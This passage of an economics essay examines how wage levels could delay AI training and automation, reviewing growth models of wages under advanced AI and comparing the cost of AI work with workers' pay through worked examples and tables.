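The calculation assumes that wages are permanently lower but the budget keeps growing at the same rate. If lower wages also slowed that growth, the delay would keep increasing. For example, a budget that triples each year takes 4.2 years to grow a hundredfold, while one that doubles each year takes 6.6 years. The delay also depends on the starting growth rate. If spending doubled every three years, as Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to do, halving the budget would delay a run of a given cost by three years.

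The shortest delay in the table, 3.5 months, also assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before. But developers count on the same expected revenue to pay for both algorithm research and training. If they cut both, algorithms might improve more slowly every year, and the delay would be longer.

Other conditions would make the delay shorter. If the elasticity were 0.5, the delay would fall from 7.6 months to 3.8. Developers may also be limited by chips and electricity, which suppliers cannot provide immediately. In *GATE*, each additional unit of computing costs more when the economy tries to expand supply quickly, so halving total spending would reduce the amount of new computing by less than half.

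### One model for many labour markets

The calculation so far assumes that wages fall everywhere. A fall in one country would matter much less, because a developer can recover the cost of training from customers in every country where it sells. Cotra explained on the AXRP podcast how a single trained model could be copied and used throughout the economy, and *GATE* likewise treats training as a fixed cost.

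Most of that revenue is likely to come from places where labour is expensive. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but produces about 3.5 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, compared with about 26 per cent for the United States. The table assumes that each country's share of the wages AI could replace equals its share of world output, and that budgets triple each year in proportion to those wages.

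| Where wages halve | Fall in the wages AI could replace worldwide | Delay to a run of a given cost |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.75% | 6 days |
| United States | 13% | 46 days |
| Everywhere | 50% | 230 days |

Cheap labour in India could delay the use of AI there by much more than six days, but it could hardly delay the training of a model whose main customers are elsewhere. Local wages mattered more to the inventors of the spinning jenny, who had no easy way to sell a machine to every country at once.

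The market for AI is only partly global. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, for example, and many governments and companies outside China are reluctant to use Chinese models. If developers could sell only at home, their country's wages would matter more. But the United States and China are both very large markets, and higher American wages would still support investment by American developers.

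Competition between developers could further weaken the effect of wages. Suppose AI can do work for $1 that an employer now pays a person $20 to do. A developer with no competitors could charge almost $20, so its revenue would fall by about half if the wage fell to $10. If several developers offered equally good models, competition would push the price towards $1, and the fall in wages would hardly affect that price. Customers would keep most of the savings. Investors might then be unwilling to fund very expensive training runs, but because of competition rather than low wages.

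Real developers are probably somewhere in between. The developer of the best model can charge more until competitors catch up. The assumption that budgets are proportional to wages is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical case, unless a fall in revenue makes investors lose confidence and cut funding by a larger percentage than revenue fell.

### Spending to keep up with rivals

Companies also invest in AI for reasons other than replacing workers. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could benefit from better AI, or lose users to a company that has it, even if AI replaced no workers.

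A hypothetical company expects to earn $60 billion by selling AI that replaces labour, and fears losing $100 billion from its existing business if a competitor develops better AI first. It would therefore be willing to spend up to $160 billion. If wages halved, the expected earnings would fall to $30 billion and the maximum spending to $130 billion, a reduction of 19 per cent. With budgets that triple each year, this would delay a given training run by a little over two months, compared with about eight months if the whole budget halved.

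However, rivalry does not always make spending less sensitive to wages. A company that only wants to stay ahead of its competitors just needs to outspend them. If lower wages led one company to cut its budget, the others could cut theirs without falling behind, and the reduction might spread through the industry.

Governments have motives that depend even less on wages. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, which presents leadership in AI as a matter of national security as well as economic strength. Davidson expected military and strategic incentives to increase investment as AI approached full automation. The United States paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which Cotra uses as comparisons, without expecting to save on labour. If private investors withdrew, a government could in principle finance a large training run for similar reasons, although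 organising one might take years.

In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta announced plans to invest about $500 billion between them that year, much of it in data centres for AI. The total is about 1 per cent of what the world's employers pay workers. The spending could make sense as an investment in replacing labour, as a defence of existing businesses or as a way to sell computing to other companies, so it is unclear from the total how much of it depends on wages. But developers cannot justify spending this much indefinitely without revenue, and replacing or assisting workers is the most obvious source of revenue on that scale.

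### Wages as a cost of building AI

Developers also employ people, so lower wages can make AI cheaper to build. Some of them prepare training data by labelling text and images, writing example answers or judging which of a model's responses is better. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Kenya labelled text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama for less than $2 an hour. If the same work had cost $20 an hour, developers would have bought less of it or had less money for other things.

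Cotra assumed that data would cost little compared with computing, and neither Davidson nor *GATE* includes data as a separate input. Epoch AI warns that leaving out data could make GATE's predicted dates too early, especially for complex tasks that require data from the physical world.

Suppose a $1 billion project spends $600 million on computing, $250 million on researchers and $150 million on preparing data. If pay for data work halved, the developer could spend the $75 million it saved on computing, an increase of 12.5 per cent. If computing budgets tripled each year, it could then afford a given run about 39 days sooner. If researchers' pay halved as well, the developer would have a total of $200 million more for computing and could afford the run about three months sooner.

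If all wages halved and the total budget fell in proportion, to $500 million, the project could employ the same people for $200 million and spend $300 million on computing, half as much as before. The run would be about eight months late, as in the original example. If the budget halved but the cost of staff and data stayed at $400 million, only $100 million would remain for computing, and the delay would be much longer.

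As models have improved, developers have relied more on professionals such as lawyers, doctors and programmers to write difficult problems and grade the answers. Mercor, a company that recruits such people for AI laboratories, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Very cheap labour is less useful for this work, so low wages in poor countries probably help AI development less than they did a few years earlier. Developers can also use AI to produce and grade some of the data they need.

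AI researchers are the most expensive workers involved, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. As with programmers, their high pay increases the reward for automating their work. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who cost $2 million a year each. If AI took over a quarter of their tasks, they could spend all their time on the rest and do the work of 1,333 people. Hiring the extra 333 researchers instead would cost about $667 million a year. If researchers cost $200,000 each, the saving would be about $67 million.

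Speeding up research may be an even stronger reason to automate it than saving on researchers' pay. Few people have experience training the largest models, so a laboratory that wants ten times as many researchers might be unable to hire them at any realistic salary. In Davidson's model, automating half of research tasks at least doubles the amount of research that people and AI can do together, and could increase it up to eightfold if there were enough AI to do the automated half very quickly. The actual gain could be smaller because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

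An AI laboratory can develop its next model sooner by using its current one to write code or run experiments, whereas a bakery that uses AI to check its ingredients only saves money. Davidson expected laboratories to adopt AI quickly for research because they would face fewer regulations and less distrust from customers. The wages of a few thousand researchers, though a small share of the world's wage bill, could therefore have a disproportionate effect on when human-level AI arrives.

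## What growth models of advanced AI say about wages, 2017 to 2026

AI that takes over much of the world's work will change wages for the work that remains, although forecasts of AI spending usually take wages as given. Higher wages would increase the reward for automating the next task, while lower wages would reduce it through the feedback that Acemoglu and Restrepo described in 2018. Economists who model advanced AI disagree about whether wages will rise or fall, mainly because they make different assumptions about capital, land and how easily machines can replace people.

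### When the remaining work becomes a bottleneck

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied an observation by the economist William Baumol to AI. Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, such as many services, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

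Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two equally important groups of tasks. The elasticity of substitution between the groups is 0.5, so extra work in one group only partly makes up for a shortage in the other. If *m* is the amount of work done in the first group and *h* the amount in the second,

output = 4 × *m* × *h* / (*m* + *h*)

At first, 50 people work in each group, output is 100 and everyone earns 1. Machines then take over the first group, and its workers move to the second, so *h* becomes 100. The wage is the output that one more worker would add:

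wage = 4 × (*m* / (*m* + *h*))²

| Work done by machines | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (people do both groups) | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50, the same as people did before | 133 | 0.44 | 33% |
| 100, twice as much | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 500, ten times as much | 333 | 2.78 | 83% |
| Unlimited | 400 | 4.00 | 100% |

If the machines match the old output of their tasks, the wage falls to 0.44, because twice as many people compete to do the second group of tasks. If the machines produce ten times as much, the second group becomes the bottleneck and the wage rises to 2.78. Even unlimited machine work can only quadruple output, and almost all income then goes to people because the machines' work is nearly free.

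Suppose an inventor could build a machine that does the remaining work at a cost of 0.80 per worker replaced. It would save 0.20 per worker at the original wage of 1 and 1.98 at a wage of 2.78, but it would lose money at a wage of 0.44. Automating the next task therefore becomes more profitable if the earlier machines are very productive, but can become unprofitable if they are barely better than people.

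Labour's share of income falls when machines take over another task and rises when they get better at the tasks they already do. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that these effects can balance, so workers may keep a substantial share of income even when machines do nearly everything.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes the tasks that people still do as weak links. For example, a computer can do a huge calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do. He argues that growth will not speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of these tasks. The last few could then be worth a great deal to whoever automates them.

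Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a similar model to study past growth in the United States. They estimated that within individual tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks people automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs, so their results are not evidence that high labour costs attract automation.

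### A race between automation and capital

In the two-group example, the wage depends on how much the machines produce, which depends on how many machines investors have built. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this as a race between automation and the growth of capital. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a certain threshold, which rises at a fixed rate regardless of wages.

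Korinek and Suh also let workers return to tasks that machines can do. In the example, some workers would go back to the first group as soon as the wage in the second fell below 1, which would keep the wage at 1. The wage can therefore fall to 0.44 only if something stops workers from returning, such as workplaces that suit only machines.

In one growth model, wages cannot fall below what a worker could earn by doing tasks that machines can do. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation first raises wages and then lowers them towards this floor. In one example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines do 91 per cent of tasks. Rising wages are therefore a poor guide to wages when automation is nearly complete.

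Investors respond to automation by building more machines, which raises wages again. The effect on wages depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas to the values they use in their simulations.

| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
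| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, and wages fall to the floor |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9 per cent, because there is plenty of capital to use in the newly automated tasks. Above that rate, investors cannot build machines quickly enough. Above 18 per cent, workers become so plentiful relative to the remaining tasks that they have to compete with machines.

These results assume that some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh also simulated cases in which machines can eventually do every task. If this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour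 scarce. The reward for automating the difficult tasks would presumably fall and rise with wages.

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the floor is about 64 per cent below the initial wage. The economist Philip Trammell argues that their method cannot show how low wages would go. They fitted an equation to today's economy, then made machines perfect substitutes for people while holding another parameter fixed. Trammell points out that they had no particular reason to hold it fixed, and that other choices could give almost any wage. The choice affects how far wages collapse but not the race.

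Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. In an extension of the model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Those whose skills machines have matched earn the wage floor, while a shrinking group earns more and more. Labour for the few remaining human tasks would then be very expensive, which would make those tasks very profitable to automate, even though most labour was cheap.

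### When more capital leads to more automation

In Korinek and Suh's model, more capital never lowers wages, because it does not affect which tasks machines can do. Acemoglu (2025) dropped that assumption in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*. In his model, an inventor decides how far to automate, and plentiful capital makes automation more attractive.

In one of his examples, *k* is capital per worker and θ is the extent of automation, between 0 and 1:

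output per worker = (1 − θ) × *k*^θ

The inventor earns the most by choosing θ = 1 − 1/ln *k*, and the wage is then (1 − θ)² × *k*^θ. The table shows the results for different amounts of capital.

| Capital per worker | Extent of automation | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 7.4 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 1.20 |

If the technology stayed the same, increasing capital from 3 to 5 would raise the wage from 0.91 to 0.96. But the inventor responds by automating more, and the wage falls to 0.71. Once automation is extensive, more capital leads to little further automation, and wages rise again.

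Acemoglu then built a growth model in which inventors also make workers more productive, so wages rise in the long run. If households in the model save more, capital becomes more plentiful and automation increases. Wages immediately fall below the path they would otherwise have followed, then grow more slowly.

Falling wages do not discourage automation in these examples, because the growth of capital that lowers wages also makes machines more worthwhile. A fall in wages alone therefore does not show that the incentive to automate has weakened, since that incentive also depends on the cost and supply of machines.

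Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about wages. They proved that in a competitive economy with a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at one particular labour share. If the labour share is above that level, further automation reduces it but raises wages. They estimated that the share was above that level in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

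If these estimates are right, the next round of automation will raise the cost of labour and so increase the reward for automating further. But the estimates assume competitive markets and come from a period when machines could do far fewer tasks, so they provide little evidence about wages when automation is almost complete.

### The price of computing as a ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power. Computing power is limited, so using it for one job means giving up what it would produce elsewhere. Suppose AI needs 1,000 units of computing to do an hour of a receptionist's work, and each unit would produce 3 cents of output elsewhere. Replacing the receptionist then costs $30 an hour, so the receptionist's wage cannot stay above that.

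Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If only people could do it, its price would rise without limit, so AI eventually takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary.

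In Restrepo's model, cheap labour can permanently prevent the automation of some supplementary work. If enough people are available to do this work, their wage can stay below the cost of the computing that would replace them. Waiting does not necessarily change this, because the value of a unit of computing eventually settles at a positive level.

Some forecasts define human-level AI as machines doing every task "better and more cheaply" than people. In the long run of Restrepo's model, AI can do every task, but people may still be cheaper for some supplementary work. If so, AI would never meet the literal definition, even though the economy would already depend almost entirely on it.

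Before that point, the effect of wages depends on whether algorithms or computing power limit automation. If algorithms are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Wages for a skill can then drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that required it. If computing power is the limit, AI can already do the task, but firms wait until it costs less than the workers, which takes longer where wages are low.

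Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. If they were lower, workers could leave, set up an economy without AI and produce what they used to, which would be more than they were adding to the AI economy. Total output would then rise, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If the workers needed land, they would have to outbid the owners of AI for it.

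### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Scarce land is central to a more pessimistic argument by Matthew Barnett. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he treats AGI as a huge addition to the labour force. His argument uses a standard formula for output. With illustrative exponents, it is

output = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1

where *A* is technology, *L* is labour, including AGI, *K* is capital and *W* is land. If AGI increased labour a thousandfold and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 94 per cent. Barnett thinks something like this could happen in the short run if computer hardware is much easier to expand than railways or factories. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by only half, because land would then be the only thing in short supply.

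Better technology could make up for that loss, and in the second case *A* would only have to double. Barnett accepts that AGI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for many years. But he argues that technology cannot improve for ever, since growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. Once progress slows, adding more AGI would keep pushing wages down. Without AGI, wages too low to live on eventually reduce the number of workers, which raises pay again. AGI removes this limit, because a machine can keep working for any wage that covers its running costs.

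Some economists reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in the work where they are least inferior to machines. Barnett agrees that this could give everyone work, but points out that it does not guarantee a wage anyone could live on. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Trammell set out more precisely when wages would fall. He argues that if a robot could do a person's work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the electricity would become very valuable and its price would rise, so employers might still hire the person. If robots and other capital grow together and no resource is scarce, the effect resembles an increase in population, which need not lower wages. Wages reliably fall if robots are near-perfect substitutes for people and a scarce resource also limits output. He thinks the second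 condition holds only weakly at present, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. Barnett replied that they had identified almost the same conditions, and that he simply considered them fairly plausible.

Trammell also described how wages could fall without any scarce resource. Investors can put capital into machines that work alone or into tools that people use. If the machines improve faster, investors move their money out of the tools. In a simple version of his example, where labour and tools have equal weight, doubling the productivity of the machines halves the wage.

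Even very low wages in Barnett's scenario would not make AGI a bad investment. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, output rises about 500-fold. Payments for human and artificial labour make up 60 per cent of that output, and nearly all of them go to the owners of the AGI. The price of an hour of work halves, but the owners sell vastly more hours. Wages also fall only after AGI exists, so the fall could delay AGI only if investors expected it and thought it would reduce their own profits.

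### Models in which the pace can change

Most of these models cannot show whether wages affect the pace of automation, because the pace is an assumption. In Korinek and Suh's model and the basic model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines become able to do more tasks on a fixed schedule. In Restrepo's model, the cost of labour affects when firms use AI, but not how fast algorithms and computing power improve. Barnett and Trammell mainly compare wages before and after full automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* lets investment respond to economic conditions, but its users cannot set the wage.

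In several papers from 2026, the amount of automation depends on economic conditions. In one of them, *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms decide how much to automate, and displaced workers push down wages. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour, AI costs $10, and a displaced worker's spending falls by 40 per cent of the old wage. A firm that automates saves $20, while firms as a whole lose $12 in sales. If the wage falls to $15, the firm saves only $5, so it has less reason to automate. But firms as a whole now lose $6, which is more than the firm saves. The firm may still automate, because most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms. Falling wages therefore slow automation, but firms still automate more than is good for them collectively.

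*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the pace of automation as dependent on data. Production generates records of how the work was done, which developers can use to train AI. Better AI then takes over more tasks, and its work produces more data. Data from one task can also help to automate similar ones, so automation may advance quickly in a few closely related industries and more slowly elsewhere.

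In the basic version of the model, with a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls slowly in the last stage, as a power of time. If that power were −1, for example, a share of 20 per cent after ten years would fall to 10 per cent after twenty and 5 per cent after forty. AI could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, wages rise at first and then stagnate, as the loss of tasks cancels out the gains from better machines.

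In this model, people keep doing a task for longer when labour is cheap, but their work also produces data that will help to replace them. Cheap labour may therefore delay the use of AI more than it delays improvements in AI. Farboodi and colleagues do not estimate either delay.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, argue that automation is also limited by the money available to pay for it. Part of that money comes from workers' savings, so automation that reduces wages can leave less to fund further automation. They use the term "breakaway" for the point at which the owners of capital and AI save enough to finance further automation without workers' savings.

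Lower wages can either slow automation or help fund it, depending on who receives the lost income and how much of it they save. Suppose continued automation requires $100 billion of investment a year. Owners save $70 billion and workers save a tenth of their $400 billion in wages, for a total of $110 billion. If wages fell to $250 billion and owners' income did not change, total saving would drop to $95 billion and automation would have to slow down. But if the lost $150 billion went to owners who saved 30 per cent of it, owners alone would save $115 billion, enough to fund the investment without workers' savings.

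## What AI costs compared with a worker, 2024 to 2026

The growth models assume a cost for using AI to do an hour's work. Since 2024, researchers have been able to compare actual AI prices with wages. The first detailed comparison covered computer vision, and it now mainly shows what automation cost before general-purpose models became cheap.

### The 2024 study of computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked which visual tasks American firms would save money by automating. They identified 420 such tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, such as checking that a tray holds every item it should. People who knew the work estimated how accurate a replacement would have to be. Svanberg and colleagues then calculated the cost of a system that accurate, and assumed that a firm would want it if

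engineering + data + training + running costs < cost of the labour it replaces

over five years, with future amounts discounted at 5 per cent a year.

Engineering cost an estimated $1,765,000 to set up a system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it, whatever the task. Data cost more for tasks that needed greater accuracy. Running the finished system was cheap because a suitable cloud computer cost 34 cents an hour.

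Their example is a bakery with five bakers, who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A machine that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the machine would cost. On the figures above, a firm would need about 220 bakers to recover the cost of the engineering alone, or about 440 if bakers earned half as much.

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 per cent of pay in American businesses outside farming. Firms would have saved money by automating tasks that made up 23 per cent of that pay, or 0.4 per cent of all pay. News reports sometimes apply the 23 per cent figure to work in general. For example, Shibu (2026) reports it as 23 per cent of jobs in *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees*.

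Labour costs affected the result only modestly. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if each system were worth twice as much as the workers it replaced, the share worth automating would rise from 23 to 30 per cent. Doubling wages would have the same effect if the system's cost stayed the same. The number of workers one system could replace mattered far more. If a single system could do a task for every firm in the country, the share would rise to 88 per cent.

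The estimate has weak points. The engineering costs came from one earlier project, and there were no cost data for the roughly 40 per cent of tasks that needed more than 95 per cent accuracy. But the result did not depend heavily on any one cost assumption, since changing them one at a time raised the share to 33 per cent at most. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49 per cent, because so many firms have only a little of each kind of work.

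They therefore expected automation to be gradual. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the research, describes two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, and they automate the rest only once systems become much cheaper or new business models emerge.

### What language models changed

General-purpose language models provided such a business model, because customers pay only for the tokens they use. A small firm pays roughly the same price per task as a large one, so whether automation saves money depends less on the firm's size than it did with vision systems, and more on the hourly cost of its workers.

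Svanberg and colleagues had foreseen part of this, noting that language models adapt to new settings better than vision models do, and that firms already hold a lot of text that can be used to adapt them. But a firm that rents a language model can't decide how accurate it has to be, as it could when building a vision system, and has to pay people to find and correct the model's mistakes.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 workplace tasks. Experienced workers gave the answers over 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without changes. On average, 60 per cent of answers met that standard, 50 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's and 27 per cent were better. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success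 rate of the leading models rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

The models' success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that took a person ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues concluded that AI is improving gradually across most written work, rather than suddenly taking over one kind of task after another. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at 88 to 97 per cent of these tasks by 2030, though Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario.

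The study covered only tasks with written output that an earlier model had classed as suitable for AI, so real jobs may be harder. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on its own staff's work. According to *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The cost of using a model with a 70 per cent success rate also depends on how predictable its failures are. Thompson points out that a model might do some tasks well every time and fail at others, or succeed at each task only some of the time. In the first case, a firm can learn which tasks to hand over and then do little checking, but in the second, someone has to check all the work.

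Suppose a person takes *h* hours to do a task, and the AI charges *c* for an attempt that succeeds with probability *p*. Someone on the same pay spends *r* hours checking each attempt, catches every failure and does the failed tasks from scratch. The break-even wage, above which the AI is cheaper than the worker, is then

*c* / (*p* × *h* − *r*)

The table shows the result for a 90-minute task with a 70 per cent success rate and a price of $4 per attempt.

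| Time to check each attempt | Time saved per task | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 48 minutes | $5 |
| 45 minutes | 18 minutes | $13.33 |
| 60 minutes | 3 minutes | $80 |
| 63 minutes or more | None | No wage is high enough |

The AI costs the same in every row, so only the checking changes the break-even wage. A firm that cannot check output quickly may gain nothing from AI even where labour is very expensive.

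### Why firms stop short of full automation

Many firms could reduce checking by paying for a more accurate system. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled this choice in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, again using computer vision as the example. In their model, firms choose how accurate to make a system, and people do the remaining work.

Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. In the formula Svanberg and colleagues used to estimate costs, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as much data. A firm might therefore gain by automating most of a task but lose money by automating the rest. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often remain the cheapest arrangement, even in the long run.

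The later study estimates that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. This figure is hard to compare with the first study's 23 per cent, because that study considered only automating whole tasks. In both studies, the share rises sharply if many firms can use the same system.

Steeply rising costs also limit the effect of wages. Suppose the only cost is data and the work left for people is proportional to the error rate. With the same formula, doubling wages would lead a firm to buy nearly twice as much data, but this would reduce the work left for people by only about 7 per cent. Halving the price of data would have the same effect.

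This argument is strongest when each firm pays for its own improvements. Developers of general-purpose models spread the cost of improving accuracy over all their customers, and each new model usually makes fewer mistakes at no extra development cost to the firms that use it. But some firms need a person to take responsibility even when the AI is rarely wrong. TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?* describes Litera, a legal software company where AI writes nearly 70 per cent of the code. An engineer still has to review and approve every line, because an error could expose Litera's customers to legal claims.

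### Falling prices and rising bills

In 2026 several companies found that AI cost more than they had expected. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said in April that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes users with monthly bills above $150,000 and a Stockholm engineer who thought he spent more on Anthropic's Claude than he earned. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited what employees could spend. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day, or roughly $150,000 in a working year.

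The payments company Ramp has spending data on more than 70,000 American businesses. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, reports that the top 1 per cent of these firms spend that amount on AI, while the median firm spends $11.38 per employee per month. A Chinese article on the same data, Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026), puts the average pay of an American software engineer at about $16,000 a month, more than twice what the top 1 per cent spend on AI per employee.

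A firm can spend more on AI than on staff and still pay less for each piece of work. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and completes ten projects, or $20,000 per project. If another $200,000 of AI lets the engineer complete 25 projects, the cost falls to $16,000 per project. Catanzaro's team develops AI, so much of its computing may go into experiments that extra employees could not replace.

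The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question.

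A firm's AI bill can rise even as the price of a given task falls, because firms do more with AI and switch to better models. Suppose a firm pays $1 each for 1,000 tasks. A year later, the same tasks cost 7.7 cents each, or $77 in total. If the firm also uses a newer model for 500 harder tasks at $6 each, its bill roughly triples, from $1,000 to $3,077.

The pattern is similar at OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. According to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid for a million tokens fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026. Over the same period, weekly use grew from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion, so weekly spending rose about 60-fold. Some of that growth came from new customers, but each task can also use more tokens than before. Business Standard's *Tokens to usage* says that an agent, which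 plans its work, looks things up and checks the results, can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a chatbot on the same task.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the length of tasks that AI could do for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. That length doubled about every three months, even at the smallest fraction tested. This suggests that newer models' new abilities don't come mainly from spending more on each task, although these models often use more tokens. However, AI may have succeeded mainly at the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make it look more affordable than it is for typical work.

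### How fast is the price really falling?

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure assumes that a buyer always switches to the cheapest model that can reach a given score. Few firms do this, and one that did would have to test each new model before trusting it with its work. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the full study, adds that developers may train models specifically for the tests and that a good score is not the same as useful work.

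Other researchers have found slower falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts list prices for differences in ability, as statisticians do for computers and other products that improve quickly. Its main estimate is that the price of a token at a fixed level of ability fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.67-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, though the true figure could be from 10 to 59 per cent.

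Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it covers models at every price, while Epoch AI followed only the cheapest way to reach each score. This does not explain the whole difference, because even the lowest price among models above a fixed level of ability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. Epoch AI also counted the tokens each model used, so its measured price falls when models need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. Zhu also tried to calculate the price of a completed task, but he had token counts from only one point in time, so he could not tell whether that price had risen or fallen.

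The most relevant price for judging how wages affect automation is what a firm pays for a finished piece of work of acceptable quality. That price probably falls more slowly than 13-fold a year, because firms don't always use the cheapest model and real work is less uniform than a test. But it could fall faster than Zhu's price per token if models learn to do the same work with fewer tokens.

### How long low wages delay the switch

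Suppose AI can already do a task, and the cost of using it falls by the same factor every year. AI then becomes cheaper than expensive workers first and cheaper than low-paid workers later. The delay between the two dates is

delay in years = ln(higher wage ÷ lower wage) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

If AI costs $100 to do the work a person does in an hour, and its cost falls 13-fold a year, it becomes cheaper than a worker who costs $50 an hour in just over three months, and cheaper than one who costs $5 an hour in about 14 months. The gap between the two is about 11 months, and would be the same if AI started at $1,000.

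The table gives the delay at different rates. For comparison, it includes Pplware's figures for computing and lithium-ion batteries.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Delay if wages are half as high | Delay if wages are a tenth as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Test scores, average (Roodman and Bye) | 3 months | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold | Test scores, two years after a model first reaches them (Roodman and Bye) | 5 months | 18 months |
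| 1.67-fold | Tokens of the same quality (Zhu) | 16 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | Computing, 1940 to 2001 (Pplware) | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 1.16-fold | Lithium-ion batteries, 1991 to 2024 (Pplware) | 4.7 years | 15.5 years |

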